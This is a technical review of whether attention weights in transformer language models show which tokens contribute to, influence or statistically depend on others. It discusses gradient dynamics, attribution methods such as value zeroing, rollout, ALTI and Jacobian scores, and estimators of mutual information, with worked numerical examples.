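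The paper concludes that attention weights aren't directly interpretable. This is a reasonable worry about using them to measure contribution, since many different sets of weights produce the same sum. But the argument keeps the value vectors fixed, while sensitivity measures how the output responds when they change. In the example, raising the middle token's value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05 if its weight is 0.5, and by 0.1 if its weight is 1. Two sets of weights can therefore give the same output for one text but different outputs after a small edit. The model also computes only one of these sets. So the proof that nobody can recover the weights from the output doesn't show that the weights are arbitrary.

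### How training sets the scores

Training measures a model's errors with a number called the loss and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss at o_i, which is the direction in which moving the output would increase the loss fastest. Raising the score s_ij moves the output by a_ij (v_j − o_i) per unit, so the gradient of the loss on the score is

∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij g_i · (v_j − o_i)

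In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive how training changes attention scores in a single head. Gradient descent raises the score of token j when v_j would reduce the loss more than the current output does, and lowers it when v_j would do worse. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the same rule occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than its average.

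Suppose that in "The cat sat" the loss falls when the first coordinate of the output rises, so that g_i = (−1, 0). "The" and "cat" both have a 1 in that coordinate, so they are equally useful. Per unit of learning rate, training raises the score of "cat" by 0.16 and that of "The" by only 0.02, and lowers that of "sat" by 0.18. The increase is larger for "cat" because each change is multiplied by the token's current attention weight. When two tokens are equally useful, the score of the one with more attention rises faster, so their weights can end up very different.

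Training also changes the value vectors. Agarwal and colleagues show that v_j moves opposite to the sum of the gradients g_i, each weighted by a_ij, so tokens that attend strongly to token j influence v_j most. This makes v_j more useful to those tokens, which raises their scores for token j further. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this feedback makes value vectors specialise. They also say that attention often settles early in training while the values keep changing. In that case, a head's attention map may stay nearly the same through much of training while the tokens' contributions change.

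If training could set the scores freely for a single text, it would stop when g_i · v_j was the same for every attended token. Moving a little attention between two of these tokens would then not change the loss, even if one had a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.1. Training a real model never reaches this state exactly, because all scores come from the same W_Q and W_K, which have to work for every text. Even so, there is no reason to expect a token's weight to be proportional to how much a little more attention to it would reduce the loss.

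Saturation can also keep a useful token's weight low. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to its attention weight, so training barely raises the score of a token that gets almost no attention. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, show that when one token dominates, the gradient for another shrinks exponentially with the gap between their scores. At a gap of 8, the second token's weight is about 0.0003, so its gradient is also very small.

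Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on synthetic code to look for this effect. They first taught it to copy variables and then, from step 1,500, to add them. In both tasks, attention at first went mainly to symbols such as "=". Accuracy rose quickly at about the time attention to the variables overtook attention to the symbols. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't by itself prove that saturation caused the delay. If they are right, a useful token sometimes gets a near-zero weight because the model hasn't learned to use it.

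### What the scores learn from the data

The score gradient describes one step on one text. Over many texts, the updates add up in the query and key matrices, and some theorists have worked out what these matrices come to contain. An early paper, *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024), shows that in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, the gradient of the attention matrix encodes the mutual information between tokens.

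In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to natural text. They prove that in the first steps of training, the parameters closely follow simple statistics of the training text. The output matrix encodes which words tend to follow each word. The value matrices combine this with statistics on which words tend to appear earlier in each word's context. The combined query-key matrix gives a high score to an earlier token if it helps to predict what comes after the current one. In a collection of children's stories, for example, "pond" and "lake" are among the words most strongly associated with a later "fish".

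Early in training, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the value matrices roughly in proportion to the square of that number, and the query-key matrices in proportion to its fourth power. The attention scores therefore form last, when the model has already partly learned what each token's value is useful for.

The proof assumes a model without feed-forward blocks, with one head per layer, very small random starting values, and updates computed from the whole training set at once. It also covers very little training. For the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on stories, with 200-token sequences and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem's limit is about five steps.

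The predictions stayed accurate for longer than the period the proof covers. At ten times that learning rate, the cosine between predicted and learned matrices was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with feed-forward blocks and many heads per layer. Its attention matched the theory well early in training in every layer but the first, then gradually moved away from it. In the middle layer they examined, individual heads diverged from one another sooner than in an early or a late layer.

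Zhao and Du analyse a later stage, after a head has escaped saturation. They split each token's representation into a signal, which tokens in the same role share, and random noise from the context. If each token's noise is unrelated to other tokens' noise and to the error signal, it averages out over many texts. What remains pushes the query-key matrix to match the signals of tokens that use some information with those of the tokens that supply it, such as a variable in a program and the line that defines it. They tested their assumption about the error signal mainly on code, where the true dependencies are known.

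Both theories give a reason to expect attention to follow real relationships in the data, but they concern what helps prediction on average across a training set. A head can learn that definitions usually matter to later uses of a term, and so attend to a definition even in a text where it makes no difference.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

A token's representation carries many pieces of information, and a head may use different ones to set the weight and to supply the value. Researchers often describe a representation as a sum of features, which are directions that stand for properties such as "is a Canadian city" or "is at position 69". They find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few features out of a large set.

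If x_i and x_j are both sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the receiving token and one from the supplying token. The matrices W_Q and W_K determine how much each pair contributes to the score, and therefore which tokens the head attends to. The value vector is a sum over the supplying token's features alone, and W_V and W_O determine what each of those features adds to the output.

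Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give an example in which the two sets of features differ. A head might detect whether the previous word is an adjective. Position features would set the attention weight, while features of the word's meaning or grammar would determine the value. If someone replaced the adjective with a verb, the attention map would stay the same, and the output would change only through the value path.

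Friedman and colleagues used this breakdown to describe the heads of GPT-2 small with explicit rules. The simplest kind is a skip-gram rule, in which an earlier token and the current token together promote an output. For example, "Canadian city … speaks" promotes "English". Real heads in the first layer have rules such as "If … then". In an absence rule, the earlier token makes an output less likely. When "Montreal" comes before "speaks", it can receive a high attention score while its value fails to promote "English" or even suppresses it. It also takes attention away from any other Canadian city in the text. When a text contains both tokens that promote an output and tokens that suppress it, the outcome can depend on which kind is more frequent.

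Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the output features well. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all. The rules also worked less well in later layers. To keep the rules simple, they assumed that the features with the greatest effect on the value also have the greatest effect on the score, an assumption that fails in the adjective example.

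Absence rules seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues looked for tokens that would attract more attention than the token that promotes a feature, but have a negative effect on that feature. The share of features with such a token ranged from over a quarter in the first layer to a majority of the features with skip-gram rules. The feature was usually less active in texts that contained such a token. An attention map would show a large weight on "Montreal" whether it made "English" more or less likely.

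Friedman and colleagues point out that earlier work on tracing features through a model mostly took the attention pattern as given. It could show what a head moved from one token to another in a particular text, but not why the head attended there. Like CP-LRP, it followed the value path and left out the score path. With this approach, an edit that changed only a token's query-key features would appear to have no effect, even if it redirected most of the head's attention.

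## Does the match hold for a whole layer and across many layers?

So far we have mostly compared a token's attention weight with its effect on one head's output. But before the next layer receives anything, the current layer adds that output to token i's existing vector, normalises the sum and runs the feed-forward block. Many more layers then do the same.

### What the rest of the layer does to the mixture

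In "The cat sat", the head's output for "sat" was (0.76, 0.33), of which "cat" supplied (0.67, 0). If "sat" entered the layer with the vector (5, 5), the residual connection adds the head's output to that vector and gets (5.76, 5.33). The contribution share of "cat" in this sum is only 0.06, while that of the original vector for "sat" is 0.90. The attention map shows the weight of 0.67 on "cat" but not how little attention added to the vector.

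In 2021, Goro Kobayashi's group extended the norm-based analysis it had introduced in 2020 to the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it in BERT. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the group found that these two components largely cancel the mixing that attention does. Ferrando and colleagues likewise read the 2021 results as showing that attention has little influence compared with the residual connection.

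*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* disputes the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves its tokens. The residual connection carries forward a vector that already contains what earlier layers mixed in. So a residual share of 0.90 in layer 8 means layer 8 changed the token little, but the token could still depend heavily on other tokens through layers 1 to 7.

Normalisation divides the whole vector by one number, which scales every token's contribution equally and doesn't change their ranking by size. But it also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which can change the ranking. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the factors are 0.1 and 1, the contributions become (0.3, 0) and (0, 2), so the second token's contribution is now the larger one.

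The feed-forward block is harder to analyse. It doesn't move information between tokens, but each vector it receives is already a sum of contributions from several tokens, and the block can amplify some and suppress others. Because it includes a nonlinear step, we also can't process the contributions separately and add the results. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to one entry, and the step replaces negative numbers with zero. The step leaves their sum, 1, unchanged, but applying it to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

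Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, got around this with integrated gradients, a method that scales all the contributions up together from zero to their actual size and accumulates the gradient along the way. If the contributions to an entry sum to S and the nonlinear step turns S into g(S), with g(0) = 0, the method multiplies each token's contribution by g(S)/S. In the example, the contributions stay at 3 and −2. If their sum were negative, both would become zero. The scaled contributions always add up to the true output, although this isn't the only way to divide it.

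They applied the method to 11 masked language models (models that fill in hidden words), mostly versions of BERT, and to two small next-token predictors. For each text, they mapped the contributions before and after each component and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so zero means that the component left the order of all token pairs unchanged. On 992 Wikipedia excerpts, the feed-forward step changed the map by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed it by 0.27 and 0.38, respectively.

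The next two steps undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward step was more than twice as long as the vector the step produced, so adding the two diluted the step's effect. The normalisation that followed reduced that effect further, because its learned factors tended to shrink the few very large entries in the feed-forward output. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest factors, the feed-forward step changed BERT's map by 0.09 per layer instead of 0.21, and GPT-2's by 0.02 instead of 0.15.

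In some layers, the feed-forward step strengthened links between pieces of the same word and between words that form a name or a set phrase. How often two word pieces appear together doesn't by itself account for this, since its correlation with how much the step strengthened their link was only 0.06 to 0.14.

These results suggest that an analysis that covers the attention block but not the feed-forward block doesn't lose very much. They don't support using raw attention weights, because the maps before and after each component both used the lengths of contribution vectors. Lengths also ignore direction, which mattered a lot in the tests by Ferrando and colleagues. All of these models are small by current standards.

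### Zeroing values and measuring the whole layer

A removal test can cover the entire layer without dividing up its output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* does this with value zeroing, a method that computes its score by comparing the whole layer's output before and after the change.

The paper tested this score on grammatical agreement, where we know which word determines the correct answer. For example, BERT had to choose between "do" and "does" for the hidden word in "The pictures of Martha [hidden] not disgust Anne". Only the plural "pictures" shows that "do" is correct, so "pictures" is the cue word. The 4,276 test sentences covered agreement between verbs and subjects, determiners and nouns, and pronouns and the words they refer to. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, and in 99% after further training on half of the sentences. It could hardly be this accurate without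 using the cue word, so a good score should rank the cue word highly for the hidden word.

Raw attention weights gave the cue words lower scores than random numbers did in every layer. Multiplying the weights by the norm of the value vector raised the scores considerably. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation lowered them again, probably because a token's scores must sum to one and the residual connection gives most of that total to the hidden word's own position. Value zeroing gave the cue words the highest scores.

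Agreement with a linguist's expectations doesn't show that a score matches what the model did, so the paper added two other tests. In one, the experimenters used a probe (a simple classifier) to predict "singular" or "plural" from the hidden word's representation at each layer, and checked whether it did better in layers where a score was higher for the cue. In the other, they replaced one input word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. They compared these drops with each score, combined across layers by rollout, which the next part explains. The table gives rank correlations before and after the further training.

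| Score | With probe | With word removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Attention weight | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weight × norm | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| The same, with residual | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| The same, with residual and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Distance (Ferrando and colleagues) | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
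| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The probe column is weak evidence. BERT-base has only 12 layers, and the probe did steadily better with depth, so any score that happens to rise with depth would do well.

Gradient-based scores had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00 with the probe, and the paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for studying single layers. But these gradients measure how much the final answer depends on the representation at the cue's position in a given layer. That dependence should fall once an early layer has copied "plural" to the hidden word's position, so the gradients may well have measured it accurately even though they disagreed with the probe.

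Word removal is the better test because it measures the model's behaviour directly. Value zeroing did best, with a correlation of 0.31, and raw attention did no better than random numbers. A correlation of 0.31 still leaves most of the ordering unexplained, even for sentences in which a single word determines the answer.

### What a late layer attends to

When a head in layer 1 attends to the position of "cat", it draws on a vector that represents the word "cat" and perhaps its place in the text. By layer 20, each of the 19 earlier layers has added information from other tokens to the vector at that position. A head in layer 20 might give the position a large weight because of the word "cat" or because of information that an earlier head copied there.

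*On Identifiability in Transformers* found a great deal of mixing between tokens, but, as Ferrando and colleagues note, it also found that the original token can be recovered from hidden representations with high accuracy. So the label that an attention map prints beside a position is usually correct, but it doesn't fully describe what the head drew on.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the input words. It treats the layers as a network of paths, multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a final representation, and adds up the paths. To represent the residual connection, it gives half of each token's total to the token itself. Ferrando and colleagues write this as

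Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

where A holds one layer's attention weights, I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. Since each layer gets a single matrix, the heads have to be combined beforehand.

A two-layer transformer might process "The cat sat" with the following attention weights. In layer 1, "cat" gives a weight of 0.8 to "The" and 0.2 to itself, and "sat" gives 0.2 to "cat" and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, "sat" gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to itself. So "sat" does not attend to "The" in either layer.

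With the residual connection included, "cat" leaves layer 1 as 0.4 "The" and 0.6 "cat", while "sat" is 0.1 "cat" and 0.9 "sat". In layer 2, "sat" then takes 0.4 from the position of "cat" and 0.6 from its own. Its final composition is:

- "The": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- "cat": 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30
- "sat": 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Rollout therefore finds a dependence on "The" that doesn't appear in either layer's weights for "sat". But its size comes almost entirely from the assumption that attention and the residual connection matter equally. "The" would get 0.64, the highest score, if the residual connection carried nothing, and 0.006 if it carried 90%. Ferrando and colleagues and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* both object to the equal split, for which nobody seems to have a reason other than convenience.

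Rollout also treats attention weights as contributions, and multiplying them across layers compounds the errors. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives about 0.7 of the attention on average, or 0.35 after the equal split, which leaves 0.65 for everything else in each layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share assigned to it stays there. If every layer had the average weight, the combined share of all other tokens after 32 layers would be 0.65³², or about one millionth of the total. Rollout would therefore attribute practically every prediction to the first token.

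A deeper problem with multiplying along paths is that a head may not draw on the parts of a vector in proportion to their shares. In the example, the vector at "cat" is 40% "The", and rollout assumes that whatever layer 2 takes from this vector is also 40% "The". But a head's value matrix could pick out only the part that came from "The", or only the rest. Rollout also can't represent cancellation, since all its numbers are positive.

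### Multiplying contributions instead of weights

Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI, keeps the multiplication but builds the matrices from each token's distance-based contribution to the attention block's output. Because that output includes the residual connection, ALTI measures the connection's share for each token and layer instead of fixing it at half. A sink token with a tiny value vector also no longer receives most of the total.

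They compared ALTI with rollout, GlobEnc (which multiplies norm-based contributions in the same way as rollout) and several gradient methods. The table shows how much the probability of BERT's prediction fell, on average, when the words that each method ranked highest were deleted. A larger fall means a better ranking.

| Method | Short film reviews | Business reviews | Long film reviews | Verb agreement |
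|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI's fall is more than three times rollout's on every task. Both methods combine layers in the same way, so most of rollout's weakness in this test came from the matrices it multiplied for each layer. ALTI also did best when the experimenters kept only the highest-ranked words, except on business reviews, where it tied with one gradient method.

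Ferrando and colleagues also report that ALTI gave more similar rankings than gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. Such consistency is desirable, but it is a poor test of faithfulness, since a method that ignored the model and ranked words alphabetically would give the same rankings for all ten.

ALTI still assumes that heads pass on a mixture in proportion, and it leaves out the feed-forward step. It also stops before the final classifier, so it gives the same ranking whether one asks why a review was classified as positive or why it wasn't classified as negative. In the word-removal test on grammar, it scored 0.19 after the further training, compared with 0.31 for value zeroing.

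### Attention received and influence on predictions

With larger models, we can ask a coarser question, namely whether the tokens that receive the most attention overall are also the ones that most influence the model's predictions. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared two numbers for each token j in a text:

- marginal attention: the sum of a_ij |v_j| over all receiving tokens, heads and layers
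- marginal influence: the sensitivity of the model's next-word scores to token j's input vector, summed over every position from j onwards

They divided each by its total over the text. They measured influence by the Frobenius norm of each Jacobian block (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which they estimated from random samples because the full calculation takes a lot of computation.

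In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation within a document between influence and attention weights multiplied by |v_j| averaged 0.64 over 85 documents. With attention weights alone, it was 0.53. The comparison removes the effect of position, which would otherwise inflate the correlation because more tokens come after an early token, and these can attend to it and be influenced by it. When Maiorca and colleagues paired the attention from one document with the influence from another, the correlation fell to 0.02.

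Some agreement is expected, because a single head's sensitivity to a token is proportional to the token's weight if the weights are held fixed. But this model has 336 heads, and some transmit much more strongly than others. The length |v_j| roughly captures how strongly each head transmits, which may be why including it raised the correlation. The sum over heads could still be misleading if their effects cancelled, but in four trained models the combined effect was at most 17% smaller than if the heads wrote in unrelated directions.

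For several layers, Maiorca and colleagues write the Jacobian of the whole model as a product:

J = (I + J_L) · … · (I + J_1) = I + Σ_l J_l + terms with two or more layers

Here J_l is what layer l adds to the identity that comes from its residual connection. The single-layer terms follow the attention weights directly. The other terms describe indirect routes, like the one from "The" through "cat" to "sat", and marginal attention leaves them out. If the matrices of different heads had random orientations, each extra step would multiply these terms by about √(d_h/d), where d is the length of a representation. With gpt-oss's dimensions, this is √(64/2,880), or about 0.15. But the matrices of heads that work together in a trained model don't have random orientations, as Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument is a heuristic, not a bound.

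The paper says that marginal attention approximates the Jacobian well, but an appendix calls the agreement moderate, which seems the better word for 0.64. More importantly, this statistic doesn't measure whether attention links the right pairs of words. Suppose "it" depends on "dog" and "they" depends on "cats", but the attention weights link "it" to "cats" and "they" to "dog". "Dog" and "cats" could each still receive total attention that matches their total influence, even though both links are wrong.

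Maiorca and colleagues computed the agreement of 0.64 only for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so how much it varies between models is unknown. For 16 models from six families, they used a stand-in for influence that needs less computation, the gradient of the log-probability of the word that came next. Each model's influence by this measure correlated at 0.77 with the average of the other models' influence, and each model's plain attention correlated at 0.86 with the average of the others' attention. Which tokens matter and which ones attract attention are therefore similar across models, but these correlations don't compare attention with influence within any model.

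The agreement between models makes the 0.64 harder to interpret. Maiorca and colleagues also computed the influence of tokens in Mamba, a family of language models without attention, and compared it with the average attention of 67 other models, nearly all transformers. They found correlations of 0.42 to 0.47. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the influence of tokens had a correlation of 0.50 with the same average, only slightly below its correlation of 0.53 with the model's own plain attention, which was measured on a slightly different set of documents.

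So other models' attention predicts influence in Qwen2.5-0.5B almost as well as its own does. Part of the match must come from the text, where some words matter to any system that predicts well. In a related theorem, Maiorca and colleagues show that nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal marginal influence if the two models are smooth enough and meet mild conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. Their measurements are consistent with the theorem but don't establish the bounds it requires.

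### Measuring influence directly

One can find what influenced a prediction by computing the derivative instead of using the attention weights. Jacobian Scopes, the gradient-based scores introduced earlier, rank input tokens this way. The derivative accounts for the entire model, including every residual connection, normalisation and indirect route.

Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of input vectors with zeros and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They used six models with one to four billion parameters and two tasks: translation from German and LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context. The best of their scores significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

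Jacobian Scopes often improved only slightly on older methods. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the summary score was 1.32 for the best Jacobian Scope, 1.28 for the best older method and 0.26 for deleting tokens at random. The large gap to random deletion is the more useful result here, because it shows that derivatives picked out tokens whose removal mattered in these tests. Removing a token meant setting a vector to zero, which is a large change, and derivatives can be badly wrong for large changes, as the earlier example of a jump in the softmax showed.

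The two variants based on the whole predicted distribution and on the model's confidence usually did at least as well as the one based on the correct word, even though the test scored only that word. The exception to the general success was Gemma-3 4B on translation, where integrated gradients did better, 1.34 to 1.20. Liu and colleagues suspect that this model's alternation between local and full attention affects the gradients.

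Liu and colleagues did not include attention weights or rollout among the baselines, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse those would have done. Jacobian Scopes also don't show the route a token's influence took. A high score could come from one head in one layer or from a long chain through other positions. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a random walk of numbers, early tokens had elevated scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks.

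Computing the influences on a single prediction can be fast. In one example on a single workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the ordinary forward pass. But each backward pass covers only one prediction, so a full grid of influences for a 1,000-token text, comparable to an attention map, would take about 1,000 backward passes, whereas the model produces all its attention weights in a single forward pass.

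## Do tokens linked by attention have statistically dependent representations?

A single attention map can't show statistical dependence, which is defined only over many texts. Attention is the only route between tokens within a layer, but the amount of information that passes between two tokens doesn't rise steadily with the attention weight, so a large weight may not be a good sign of dependence.

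Suppose a head attends to two tokens with independent values x and z, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both weights are 0.5, the output is −1, 0 or 1, and its mutual information with x is half a bit. If the weight on x is instead 0.001 and the weight on z is 0.999, the output is 1, 0.998, −0.998 or −1, and each value comes from only one combination of x and z. The output then determines x exactly, so the mutual information rises to one bit even though the weight on x is 500 times smaller.

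If we round the four outputs to two decimals, only 1 and −1 remain, and the rounded output carries no information about x. The measured dependence therefore varies with the resolution of the measurement, and every estimation method has a limited resolution.

### Estimating dependence between long vectors

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. For variables with few possible values, one can estimate all three terms by counting. Hidden states almost never repeat exactly, so *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* sorts 5 million hidden states per layer into 10,000 clusters and replaces each vector with its cluster number. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) applies the same method to a recurrent network with 1,000 clusters.

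Clustering discards differences within a cluster, which lowers the mutual information. A small sample raises the estimate. For example, if you toss two fair coins twice, there is a 1 in 4 chance that each coin's second result differs from its first. One coin then appears to determine the other, and the estimate is 1 bit. In all other cases the estimate is zero, so it averages 0.25 bits for two unrelated coins.

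Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) explain in *L2M* why this error is systematic. Counting tends to underestimate entropy, and the shortfall grows with the number of possible values. If X and Y have M possible values each, they form M² possible pairs, so counting underestimates H(X, Y) the most and therefore overestimates the mutual information. For two unrelated vectors, each sorted into 100 equally common clusters, the estimated mutual information is about 0.8 bits with 10,000 samples and less than 0.01 bits with a million.

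Other estimators avoid clusters and either use the distances between neighbouring samples or train a neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Both kinds work poorly on long vectors. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier study that used both and estimated more information between two blocks of 50 tokens than between the first block and the 150 tokens after it. That is impossible, because the 150 tokens include the second block.

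Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of the entries of X and Y that correlate most strongly. It detects only linear relationships, and it overfits small samples. With two vectors of 512 numbers each and no more than 1,024 samples, some pair of weighted sums will normally correlate perfectly, even if the vectors are unrelated. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* used more than 100,000 samples, so overfitting is a minor concern there.

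Kernel measures compare two tables, one containing the similarity between the X vectors of every two samples and the other containing the similarity between their Y vectors. The score is high if samples with similar X vectors also tend to have similar Y vectors. A common version, centred kernel alignment, is biased upward. For unrelated vectors of d independent random numbers and n samples, the score is about d/(n + d) instead of zero, so 512 numbers and 512 samples give about 0.5. The bias comes from the similarity of each vector to itself, and corrected versions leave those entries out.

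Cosine similarity takes the least work, and some papers treat it as a measure of dependence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Capability in Token Space*, build what they call dependency measures from the average cosine between hidden states. An average cosine has no small-sample bias, but it measures something else. The average dot product of two vectors splits into two parts:

E[x · y] = E[x] · E[y] + (the sum of the covariances of matching entries)

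Only the second part involves the vectors varying together. If x and y are independent and each is +1 or −1, the vectors (10, x) and (10, y) always have a cosine of at least 0.98, but they share no information. The vectors (x, 0) and (0, x) always have a cosine of zero, although each determines the other.

A simple check for all of these measures is to pair each token's representation with one from a different, randomly chosen text and run the estimator again. Any estimated dependence that remains comes from the estimator or from something that all the texts have in common.

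### What researchers have measured

Few studies compare, layer by layer, the attention weight between two tokens in a transformer with the mutual information between their representations. Each study below measures a related quantity instead.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* trained three kinds of six-layer transformer: a translation model, a next-token predictor and a model that fills in masked words. It clustered hidden states to estimate how much information each one carries about the word at its position. The estimate fell from layer to layer in the next-token predictor, and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked-word model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, which the paper takes as a sign that the extra information came from other tokens. That is plausible, since processing a vector by itself can't add information about the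 original word. But the estimate would also rise if a later layer amplified information that was already in the vector but too faint for the clusters to capture.

The paper then reports an experiment on which tokens influence others. It masked a token in one layer and used a form of CCA to measure how much the other tokens' representations changed. Although CCA is a statistical tool, this measures the effect of removing a token rather than statistical dependence between tokens. It also misses some changes because CCA subtracts the mean. If masking shifted all the other representations by the same vector, the measured influence would be zero.

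Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and the difference was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-token predictor. The authors suspect that overfitting caused this extreme influence, which disappeared when they retrained the models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random. They had earlier found a head in the first layer of translation models that tends to attend to the rarest tokens in a sentence, so attention and influence agree in that case, but they didn't compare the two more generally.

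*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* makes a numerical comparison, but in models with a single attention step rather than in transformers. That step combines the hidden states of a text into one vector for a classifier. Three kinds of encoder produce the hidden states: a bidirectional recurrent network (BiLSTM), a convolutional network, and a simple network that processes each word separately.

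The experimenters ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight. They then pooled the states of each rank across texts and estimated each pool's mutual information with the model's output. Across 11 datasets, the rank correlation between attention and mutual information averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which scores each state with a small neural network, and 0.74 for a deeper version of that network. It averaged only 0.45 for what the paper calls scaled dot-product attention.

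The 0.45 correlation is weak evidence about transformers. Seven of the 11 datasets are classification tasks, which have no query, so for these the experimenters replaced the query-key product with a learned linear score for each hidden state. The other four, which cover question answering and whether one sentence follows from another, did have a query, such as the question. The correlation also describes ranks pooled over many texts, so it can't show whether the most attended word in a particular text was the most informative one.

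The high correlations may arise partly because the classifier receives only the weighted sum, so a state with a larger weight has more opportunity to affect the output and therefore to share information with it. One of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The experimenters trained further models to make similar predictions with very different attention weights, and the correlation fell by no more than 0.09 on any dataset. If quite different sets of weights all correlate with mutual information with the output, the weights may be determining which states share that information. But when the experimenters froze the hidden states and retrained only the additive attention, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly, so attention can also learn to give more weight to states that are already informative.

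The correlation was lower in models that spread their attention evenly, so small differences between weights are a poor guide to which state is more informative.

Within a transformer, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, compared attention maps with the dot products between the output vectors of each head. They used a 12-layer BERT model on texts of 128 tokens. The two patterns changed with depth as follows:

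| Layer | Attention | Similarity between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dispersed, most often to the start marker | Spread over all distances |
| 6 | Mostly near the token itself | Almost entirely between close neighbours |
| 11 | On full stops and commas | Mostly short-range, often within a sentence |

In layer 11, tokens attended to punctuation, but the most similar outputs belonged to other pairs of tokens. One head gave similar outputs to repeated words anywhere in the text, such as several occurrences of "airport". The formula for a head's output explains how this can happen. Write u_k for the value of token k before the output matrix. The dot product between the outputs of tokens i and j is then

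Σ_k Σ_l a_ik a_jl (u_k · u_l)

This is large when i and j attend to the same tokens, or to tokens with similar values, even if they don't attend to each other. If "cat" and "dog" both give all their attention to the same full stop, their outputs are identical even though the attention weight between them is zero. So similar outputs suggest shared sources but don't show that one token attended to the other. Halevi and colleagues also used unnormalised dot products, which are larger for longer vectors, and they measured similarity within single texts, which is not statistical dependence.

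*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) estimates how much syntactic information an attention head could extract from the representations at each layer of BERT and two related models. This measures the information available to a head, regardless of what its trained weights do with it.

### Using attention as a measure of dependence

Some researchers assume that attention measures dependence. In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) derive a formula for the entropy of text that holds only if tokens are independent of one another. To see how far real text departs from this condition, they trained GPT-2 models on film reviews, varying how many times the tokenizer had merged common neighbouring pieces into longer tokens. They interpret attention between different positions as a measure of statistical dependence. Attention between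 nearby tokens fell with more merging, and they conclude that the tokens had become less dependent.

They assume that attention weights track dependence but don't check this against measured mutual information. The assumption fails in both directions. Chen and colleagues describe an artificial text in which every token is the same word, chosen at random once. Any two tokens determine each other, so their dependence is as high as it can be, but a model can predict the next token from the current one through the residual connection, without attending to any other position. In a text of independent tokens, no attention pattern helps prediction, so training doesn't favour attention to the token itself. The weights still have to sum to one and may well go to other positions.

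In Im and colleagues' theory, trained attention instead gives more weight to earlier tokens that help predict the next word. In "by the pond he saw a", attention from "a" to "pond" could help predict "fish", although "a" and "pond" are almost unrelated. This kind of association also has a direction, unlike mutual information, which is symmetric.

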